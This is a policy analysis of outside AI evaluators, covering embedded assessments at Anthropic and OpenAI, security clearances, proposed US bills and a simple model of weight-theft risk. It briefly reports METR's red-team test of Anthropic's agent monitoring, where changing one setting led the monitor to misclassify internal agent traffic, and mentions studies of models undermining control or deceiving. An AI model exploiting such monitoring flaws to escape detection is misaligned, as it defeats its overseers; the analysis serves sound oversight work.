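The precedents from finance are meant to discourage examiners from going easy on a future employer. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a top financial job at a client. These rules don't stop an examiner from taking one bank's secrets to another, which is the kind of risk that AI developers worry about.

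Protecting evaluators' independence can make secrets harder to keep. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators between reviews so that they don't grow too close to the developer's staff, but each rotation means more outsiders know how the developer works.

### The first visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring. Such findings are sensitive because an intruder could use them to avoid detection. METR included the results in a public report, with some supporting detail removed.

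In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, worked inside OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to settle questions about earlier drafts of their report. They couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material for so few people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

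Neither visit is known to have led to a leak. But together they lasted about four weeks and involved very few people, so they provide little evidence about the risk of a permanent team. The visit to OpenAI also shows that people can work in a developer's offices with far less access than employees have.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's announcement describe two of the pilots. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for the other two.

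| Evaluator | What it will examine | Team and time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Specialists in model internals, using Goodfire's own software | The internals of models |
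| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers only this run | Samples of saved versions, of transcripts from training and tests, and of monitoring records |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

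OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI beyond costs such as computing. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

For most of the pilots, the main thing at risk is knowledge. OpenAI says assessors may receive internal resources including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Hurel and colleagues rated only training data high for capability reconstruction. Transluce will read raw reasoning, which the operators of the distillation campaign disclosed in September were trying to extract. Reading it on OpenAI's devices is much safer than receiving a copy, as long as those devices block bulk exports.

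Goodfire's work looks riskier for the weights because it involves analysing a model's internals. It also appears to be the kind of white-box access to a closed model that Charnock and colleagues said no outside evaluator had piloted as of January. If Goodfire's software runs on OpenAI's machines, the weights can stay there, but OpenAI would be running outside software close to some of its most valuable files. Transluce can also bring some of its own tools. Mercor's breach began with a compromised software package, so OpenAI should check outside software as carefully as it checks the people who bring it.

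OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from what it publishes, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

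Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. The ban on internal-only results protects OpenAI's secrets but keeps the public from learning about the models that outsiders have the fewest other ways to examine.

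*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for security flaws, which an attacker could exploit as soon as they were public. But publication rules only keep secrets from readers, because the evaluators already know what OpenAI wants to remove by the time it reviews their report.

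### The promise of employee-like access

The pilots are narrower than what the companies' leaders promised in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. They would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access to his company. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

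On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points focus on independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball (2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The commitments are voluntary and also cover oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

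An independent audit can involve much less access than an employee has. The auditors that Illinois will require, for example, may only have to read documents. A company could therefore keep to the Accord without giving evaluators what Altman promised, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has done this. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

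Two of the evaluators have acknowledged the difference. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, though it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo calls its current work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

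Other researchers were more critical. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

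OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Developers have a good security reason to keep evaluators out of a company-wide chat system, because a single search could turn up product plans, training methods and personal information, along with passwords that employees should not have posted. But that doesn't justify withholding every channel. OpenAI could let METR read only the channels where staff discuss the training run METR is assessing.

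The list of approved employees is harder to defend as protection against theft. An employee who wants to leak a training method can do so outside the office, and one on the list can do it in an approved meeting. The list helps prevent accidental disclosures, but it also lets OpenAI know which employees want to raise a concern with outsiders, and that may discourage them from doing so.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

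Six weeks before the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

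Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In a joint letter, the three fired researchers denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material in his work with other companies (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

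OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It didn't connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack, and it denied that they were about safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether anyone put a valuable secret at risk. There appears to be no public allegation that METR passed anything on.

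Wang described a different kind of access, to an executive's email account. She said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened the executive's email. But she said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. If so, OpenAI left in place the kind of unneeded access that Hurel and colleagues warn about in the case of outside evaluators.

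The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI later signed a new agreement with METR. Its pilots have clearer rules about which employees may talk to assessors, which could protect staff from punishment for doing their jobs. But employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may tell assessors less than the rules allow, and evaluators go on site partly to learn what those employees know.

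## Should evaluators need security clearances or cleared facilities?

Evaluators need clearances when a test involves classified information, such as nuclear weapons secrets. For most other tests, a clearance would do less to prevent theft than keeping the model's weights out of the evaluator's reach. Cleared facilities offer better protection against hackers, but they matter mainly when someone outside the developer has to hold a copy of the model.

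### How a person gets a clearance

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. In the US and the UK, people can't apply for one on their own. An American needs a sponsor, either a federal agency or a company with classified contracts, and a job that requires access to classified information.

The US has three main levels of security clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Applicants list their past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for Top Secret, interview the applicant and people who know them. In 2025 a Top Secret case took about eight months on average, although an agency can grant interim access sooner. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, but foreigners with rare skills can sometimes get limited access to information up to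 the Secret level.

In the UK, the sponsor is usually a government department or a company working for one. Security Check (SC) normally allows regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) to Top Secret. The vetting service has aimed to finish most SC cases in about five weeks and most DV cases in about 19. Non-citizens can get clearances, but Britain reserves some jobs for its citizens, and the residence requirements exclude many recent immigrants.

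### What a facility clearance covers

In the US, a "facility clearance" mostly concerns the company rather than its building. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks who owns the company and whether foreigners could control it, and the senior managers need clearances of their own. The company must also have a sponsor and a need for classified information. It needs separate approval to store classified documents at its office or run a classified network, so a company can have a facility clearance without any secure computers.

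The British equivalent, once known as List X, covers a particular site where a contractor holds material classified as Secret or above. The contractor also needs a sponsor.

Security clearances and cleared facilities exist to protect government secrets, which a developer's weights usually aren't. U.S. officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, with a few exceptions such as nuclear weapons design. An evaluator who wanted to study only a private model's weights would therefore have no classified work to justify a clearance.

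The US Department of Homeland Security has sponsored clearances for staff of private companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, so that it can warn them about threats. It could do the same for evaluators, but it would need a reason to share classified information with them.

### Who has proposed clearances for evaluators?

Few proposals for outside testing call for clearances, and those that mention them do so briefly. Hurel and colleagues suggest giving evaluators different tiers of access "depending on clearance or scope of evaluation". They list this as a protection against weaponisation; for theft, they instead recommend security screening of staff, secure enclaves and environments that block exports. They don't define "clearance", and the word "or" means that a developer could set the tiers by scope of evaluation alone.

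*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions clearances only for AAL-4, the highest of its four assurance levels. These levels describe how confident an audit should make outsiders, and they are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3. An AAL-1 audit relies mostly on the company's own statements. At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access and information about all the company's activities, and they monitor the company for years. An AAL-4 audit should catch even a company that deliberately hides small training runs.

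An AAL-4 audit "may require" clearances, because the auditors would probably need a government's help and access to national security information. The proposal calls AAL-4 infeasible today, and for now recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 does not require clearances, even though it gives auditors everything a thief would want. The proposal relies instead on protections such as monitored laptops, work on the company's premises, and "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

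One suggested use of AAL-4 is to check that the US and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. Clearances would be little help there, because a Chinese inspector could never get an American clearance, and China would have no reason to trust inspectors whom only the US had approved. The two countries would need equipment that both could check, which the AAL-4 proposal also includes.

No public plan appears to offer private evaluators a cleared site for testing frontier models, whether at a national laboratory or at CAISI. The closest proposal is a 2025 Senate bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models. The department runs the national laboratories, which already have isolated computers and staff cleared to work on nuclear weapons.

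### Classified testing already happens

In October 2024, President Biden directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of how well AI models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. By then, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, had been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment.

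President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, gave classified testing a larger role (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). It set up classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a voluntary government review before release (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to design the benchmarking process (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The NSA's director decides which models the policy covers, after working with officials from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon (eWeek, *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*).

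The agencies met their August 1 deadline. But Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA queries models on the developers' servers or receives its own copies.

Classified tests can create a reason to copy the weights. An evaluator can't enter a classified question on an ordinary commercial server, because that server isn't approved to hold it. Either the developer must have its own classified system, or the model has to move to someone else's. A test that needs only AL1 access could therefore put a full set of weights in a new place. A rule that moved all testing to cleared sites to improve security would have the same effect.

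Evaluators can sometimes avoid needing clearances by keeping classified information out of the test. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous, without handing over classified questions. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations and train a classifier on them. In a preliminary test, the classifier caught about 95% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Artificial conversations are easier to sort than real ones, so the result is better evidence for this method of sharing knowledge than for how well the classifier would work in use.

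### Weights on government computers

Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies in 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

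These models were for government scientists and analysts to use, not for evaluators to test. Still, the work at Los Alamos shows that OpenAI will place weights on a government machine when it thinks the customer and the protection are good enough. In 2023, it had told reporters that it gave the weights of its unreleased proprietary models only to Microsoft.

Venado doesn't prove that such copies are safe. OpenAI and Los Alamos have published little about who can access the weight files or what would stop staff from copying them. The laboratory has guarded nuclear secrets since 1943, and CAISI or a university could not quickly build similar security. The case supports using an existing classified site when a copy has to leave the developer, but it doesn't show that evaluators need copies.

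### What four bills would let the government demand

Members of Congress have proposed four bills that would bring government officials or independent organisations into the testing of frontier models. None is law.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test or audit | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | In the Senate since September 2025 | The Energy Department | Bar a developer from releasing a model unless it takes part; demand code, training data and weights |
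| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not yet introduced | Government evaluators inside the companies | Test models before internal or outside use; block dangerous ones |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on December 3 | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before a model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on July 23; since revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |

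Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, wrote the first bill. It is the only one of the four known to list model weights among the things officials could request. ObjectSecurity, a security vendor, says the bill's testing programme would be standardised and in some cases classified, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that break the rules. The bill doesn't appear to require the Energy Department to reach a particular security level before receiving a model. A developer could face large fines for refusing to give its weights to an office whose defences it hadn't been able to check.

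The SAFE AI Act would instead send evaluators to the model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, and Targeted News Service carried their release of the draft text on December 2. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of the three recent bills. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a minimum level of human oversight, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

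Government evaluators working inside a company wouldn't need their own copy of the weights, so this arrangement avoids creating another copy that might be less well protected. They would also be easier to clear than private evaluators, since their employer could sponsor them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) covers safety rules, penalties and emergency powers, but doesn't mention clearances or how evaluators would protect what they learn.

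Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reported on December 3, would set up a licensing system. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave the testing to independent organisations. Those organisations would need a government sponsor before any of their staff could get a clearance.

The FRONTIER Act has changed most since its introduction. It grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, and became a bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists six sponsors from both parties. Policy Gradients noted that the July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte,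 a Republican, hasn't signed on to it.

The three bills already introduced will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, which would be a good time to add rules on where evaluators may keep weights and who must approve the site's security.

### Do clearances stop insiders?

Security clearances might reduce theft in three ways. The background investigation keeps out some people with serious debts or hidden foreign ties, and may discourage others from applying. Continuous vetting, in which the American government automatically checks records for new arrests, debts and other warning signs, can catch problems that begin after clearance is granted. Finally, people who leak classified information risk long prison sentences.

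Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance, but neither the background investigation nor the threat of prison stopped him from taking documents from the NSA. He worked for contractors at the agency, and his job gave him wide access to its computers. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of documents about the agency's surveillance. A US congressional committee later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million documents. Prosecutors charged him in June 2013, but he went to Russia, which has since made him a citizen.

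Snowden said he acted because he thought the surveillance was wrong. An investigator looking for debts or foreign contacts would be unlikely to find that motive, especially if it developed after the check. The US government introduced continuous vetting only after his leaks, but its automatic record checks would probably have missed the motive too. Someone evaluating a dangerous model could come to think that what a developer was keeping secret was wrong. Such a person would be more likely to leak safety reports than weights, because publishing the weights would make the model available to everyone.

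Joshua Schulte's case is closer to the theft of a model. In 2016, Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole a collection of the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network and gave them to WikiLeaks. An internal CIA review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Even the lower figure is more than the 100 gigabytes that, going by RAND's advice, could be enough to steal a one-terabyte model. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing the tools about a year later and, according to the review, might not have known otherwise.

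Schulte had a clearance and worked at the CIA, one of the most heavily guarded organisations in the world. The review found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives and had not compartmentalised its most sensitive tools. Better limits on copying would have made the theft harder whatever his motives, and they would also work on evaluators who have no clearance.

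These cases don't show that clearances are useless. About four million Americans have been eligible for access to classified information in recent years, and only a few are known to have leaked on this scale. But there is no good comparison group of similar people who had the same access without a clearance. The count of known leakers also leaves out anyone who sold secrets and was never caught.

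Legal penalties are a weaker argument for clearing evaluators of AI models than they first appear. Joshua Schulte, who leaked CIA hacking tools, received a 40-year sentence in 2024, partly for unrelated crimes, while Linwei Ding got a year less a day for stealing Google's trade secrets. The heaviest penalties for leaks usually depend on whether the information is classified or related to national defence, not on whether the leaker has a clearance. If a cleared evaluator stole ordinary commercial weights, prosecutors would probably have to rely on the trade-secret laws they used against Ding. Britain's National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years in prison for taking trade secrets to help a foreign power, whether or not the thief has a clearance.

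### Which threats each measure addresses

| Measure | Who or what it could stop | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Personal clearance | Someone with hidden foreign ties or serious debts | A person whose loyalties change later; a stolen login |
| Continuous vetting | Someone who develops money or legal problems after the first check | A motive that leaves no record |
| Clearance of the company | A hostile owner or an untrustworthy senior manager | A dishonest junior employee |
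| Approved building and isolated network | Remote hackers, phishing and unauthorised visitors | An insider who is allowed to use the machines |
| Limits on copying and output | An insider, or an intruder using an insider's account | Ideas that people remember |

A personal clearance is most useful where technical limits fail, such as when evaluators interview staff or read training documents and can remember what they learn. It adds much less for someone who only queries a model through a limited interface, because that person can steal little.

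An isolated building mainly protects against outsiders. It would have stopped the TA419 hackers from using a stolen password over the internet, but Schulte already worked inside one. A site that holds model weights therefore needs limits on its own staff as well as isolation.

### Delay, nationality and political control

A clearance requirement would slow down testing. Stan reported that the companies that signed the White House Accord have until December 31 to hire outside auditors. An auditor who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the deadline might not have it until the end of August 2027. Developers would probably have released several new models by then. Evaluators could avoid most of this delay by keeping a group of cleared staff ready, but a small nonprofit would first have to find a sponsor.

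Losing foreign specialists to a citizens-only rule would be harder to fix. British evaluators would fare better than most foreigners, because the British and American governments can recognise each other's clearances for agreed work, but AISI also hires people who are neither British nor American. An evaluator that lost its best specialist in model internals might miss a dangerous behaviour, and the developer would gain only a little extra protection against theft.

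Clearances also give a government power over who may evaluate. In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had rejected his claims about the 2020 election. The same order suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected little effect on its business. But an evaluator that needed clearances for all its work could have lost access to every developer at once. People with clearances may also have to let the government, as well as the developer, review what they publish.

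It would be better to require clearances for particular jobs than for all evaluation staff. AISI already does something like this, asking for Developed Vetting (DV) for a job on chemical and biological risks but much less vetting for its misuse red team. An evaluator could have a few cleared people run the tests that contain government secrets and let everyone else work through interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. The cleared group would need a secure site, and the developer should ask to see the site's controls on copying before sending any weights there.

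## How much do evaluators add to the risk of theft?

An evaluator that holds a copy of a model's weights could add a lot to a careful developer's theft risk, while one that only queries the model on the developer's servers probably adds very little. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of either risk, but a simple calculation shows which numbers matter most.

### A simple model

Let p₀ be the chance that someone steals the weights from the developer in a given year. Let p₁, p₂ and so on, up to pₙ, be the chances that someone steals them through each of *n* evaluators. If these risks are independent, then:

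total risk = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one route stays safe. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that every route stays safe, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one theft.

Suppose a developer has five evaluators, each with a 0.5% chance of losing the weights. The probabilities here and in later examples are illustrative, not estimates.

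| | Developer's own risk is 10% | Developer's own risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk with five evaluators | 12.2% | 3.45% |
| Added theft risk | 2.2 percentage points | 2.45 percentage points |
| Evaluators' share of the total | 18% | 71% |

Evaluators account for a larger share of the risk when the developer's own security is better. A developer in the first column would reduce the total risk slightly more by cutting its own risk by a quarter than by removing all five evaluators. In the second column, even perfect security at the developer would leave a risk of about 2.5%.

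The share can mislead because evaluators add almost the same risk in both columns, whether the developer is well or badly defended. A well-defended developer with evaluators still has a far lower total risk than a badly defended one without them.

### How likely is theft from the developer?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. The report evidently doesn't count the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu, in which outsiders passed on copies they already had.

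We can't tell from this record whether 10% or 1% is closer to the truth. If five developers had each gone three years without a theft, the annual risk for each could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Some thefts may also have stayed secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

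The developer's risk also depends on who is trying to steal the model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it aimed to protect its strongest models from most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and insiders with access to the systems that process weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers in general at roughly SL3, which isn't meant to stop states.

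The same developer could therefore be close to the 1% case for criminals and well above the 10% case for a determined intelligence service. Evaluators holding copies would account for a larger share of the risk from criminals than of the risk from an intelligence service, because criminals have fewer ways to steal the model from the developer itself.

### Thieves choose their route

The formula treats each probability as fixed, as if a different thief tried each route. A thief with only one attempt would pick the easiest target. Evaluators add almost no risk if that target is the developer. If it is an evaluator with a poorly protected copy, the developer's own defences hardly affect the risk, as in the weakest-copy argument.

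RAND estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds, and warns that the overall chance rises when attackers make many attempts. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, so one of them could attack a developer and all its evaluators.

Thieves can also switch targets when a developer improves its security. Suppose the developer cuts its own risk from 10% to 1%, and thieves respond by concentrating on the five evaluators, whose risk rises from 0.5% to 2% each. The total risk falls by only about a seventh, from 12.2% to 10.5%.

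The formula's assumption of independence is also weak. If the developer and an evaluator use the same faulty software, one attack could work on both. Removing the evaluator might not prevent the theft in that case, so the formula would overstate how much risk the evaluator adds.

### Evaluators with several clients

Evaluators often work for more than one developer. Imagine three developers that share the same five evaluators, each evaluator holding a copy of all three models. Each developer still gets about 2.5% of risk from evaluators, just as it would with five evaluators of its own. The difference is in how the losses occur:

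- With 15 separate evaluators, the chance that at least one loses a model is about 7%, and a typical break-in takes one model.
- With five shared evaluators, the chance is about 2.5%, but a break-in can take all three models.

Sharing also makes each evaluator more attractive to a thief, so 0.5% would probably be too low. But three clients could pay for better security than one. Protecting five places well would also cost less than protecting 15, although each developer would have to trust an organisation that also held its rivals' models.

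### When the weights stay with the developer

All these examples assume that evaluators hold the weights or can easily reach them, but few do. Evaluators who work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers should add almost no risk of weight theft. If the risk is 0.01% for each of the five evaluators and 1% for the developer, the total is 1.05%, and evaluators account for about 5% of it instead of 71%.

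If one of the five then receives a copy of the model and its risk goes back up to 0.5%, the total rises to about 1.5%. That copy accounts for more than 90% of the theft risk that the evaluators add, so the developer would reduce the risk far more by taking it back than by limiting what the other four can query.

Evaluators add a little risk, because an attacker might use an evaluator's login as a first step towards the weights, but a developer's ordinary controls make the next step harder. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve requests for access to weights, and only approved company devices can log in to the systems that hold them. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave and refuses sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the login is valid. An attacker with an evaluator's login would have to get past all of these controls, unless Anthropic made exceptions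 for evaluators.

Distillation needs a separate calculation because the risk is high even without evaluators. Companies have already distilled models through customer accounts. If the risk without evaluators were 90%, five evaluators with a 0.5% risk each would raise it only to about 90.2%. But the formula treats all thefts as equal, and raw reasoning from an evaluator's account may be more useful to a thief than the answers a customer gets.

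### Employees, vendors and cloud staff

Evaluators are a small fraction of the people who could help someone steal a model. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Anthropic hasn't said how many of them can access the weights.

Cloud providers also affect the risk of theft, because developers run their models in those providers' data centres. Anthropic sells its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in late 2025 that a developer's weights are no more secure than its cloud providers. He thought a team from one of those companies could extract Claude's weights if a senior executive gave it unlimited physical access to the machines.

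Anthropic's promises about security exclude "sophisticated insiders". An Anthropic employee suggested that the term could include people at partner companies. Habryka estimated that it would then cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. The employee replied that most of them would work at Anthropic, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners were authorised to access weights. Habryka was concerned about anyone who could get to the machines, authorised or not. He later estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive.

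Another commenter said that Amazon's staff have no way to read customers' data on its servers, and that the security company NCC Group had checked this. Habryka answered that hardware rarely withstands an attacker with unrestricted physical access. He guessed there was a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think such a theft worth attempting within a year. The Anthropic employee doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

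| Group | Number of people | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees | About 5,300 | Varies widely; many probably can't reach weights |
| People covered by the broad reading of "sophisticated insiders" | 2,000 to 3,000, by Habryka's disputed estimate | Systems that process weights |
| RAND's limit at SL3 | Up to 100 | Weights, through a system that limits output |
| Apollo Research's team at OpenAI | 6 | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
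| METR's visitor to Anthropic in March 2026 | 1 | Some of the systems that monitor and secure AI agents |

If each person with access had a 0.01% chance per year of stealing the weights, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 22% with 2,500 people, 0.75% with 75 and 0.06% with six. The estimate therefore depends much more on who counts as an insider, which is disputed, than on whether a team of evaluators visits.

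This comparison understates the risk from evaluators in one respect. A new employee joins a network that the developer already defends, while an outside organisation brings another network, with its own suppliers and passwords. Vendors also bring their own networks, and RAND lists "vendors with access to information" among its routes to theft. The number of vendors with sensitive access doesn't seem to be public for any frontier developer. The breach at Mercor showed that one vendor can hold secrets from several of these developers.

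A developer needs employees, vendors and cloud staff to run its business, but it can choose not to have outside evaluators. Even a small added risk of theft from evaluators therefore needs a benefit to justify it.

### Can evaluators make theft less likely?

Evaluators may find weaknesses that a thief could have used. In the first example, five evaluators raised the total risk from 10% to 12.2%. Their work would offset that increase if it lowered the developer's own risk to about 7.7%, a cut of nearly a quarter.

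In the example where the developer's risk is 1%, the evaluators couldn't offset the risk they add. Their combined risk is about 2.5%, so the total would be higher than 1% even if they made the developer perfectly secure. Evaluators who never hold the weights, at 0.01% risk each, would only need to lower the developer's risk from 10% to 9.96%, or from 1% to 0.95%, to offset the risk they add.

Some evidence suggests that outside testing finds real flaws. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses METR found during its visit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one flaw METR found, in which changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify traffic from internal agents. This made the system much less likely to check that traffic. METR thought the flaw would be hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

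But METR was testing whether a misbehaving AI could escape detection, not whether a person could steal weights. It also judged that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Nobody has measured how much fixing the flaws lowered the chance of theft.

Research on financial auditors offers indirect support. US inspectors sometimes find that auditors have tested their clients' computer controls poorly. When auditors improved this testing, their clients became significantly less likely to suffer a data breach. Interviews suggested that the auditors gave companies useful information and a stronger incentive to fix problems. But these auditors were checking financial systems, and an evaluator who asks a model about biology learns little about the developer's network.

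Fixing security weaknesses can reduce the risk of theft enough to offset the risk evaluators add. A study of Israeli companies estimated that, for large firms using cloud services, having 18 of 20 security precautions instead of 13 cut the chance of a cyber incident from 81% to 58%. This relative fall of 28% is somewhat more than evaluators need to offset the risk they add in the 10% example. But a cyber incident can be much less serious than the theft of a model, and the estimate is for the effect of the precautions, whether or not an outsider recommended them.

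A developer could also hire security testers without letting anyone evaluate its models, so evaluators should get credit only for flaws that the developer and those testers would have missed. METR's finding may be one of them, since monitoring AI agents is a new field that many security companies don't know well.

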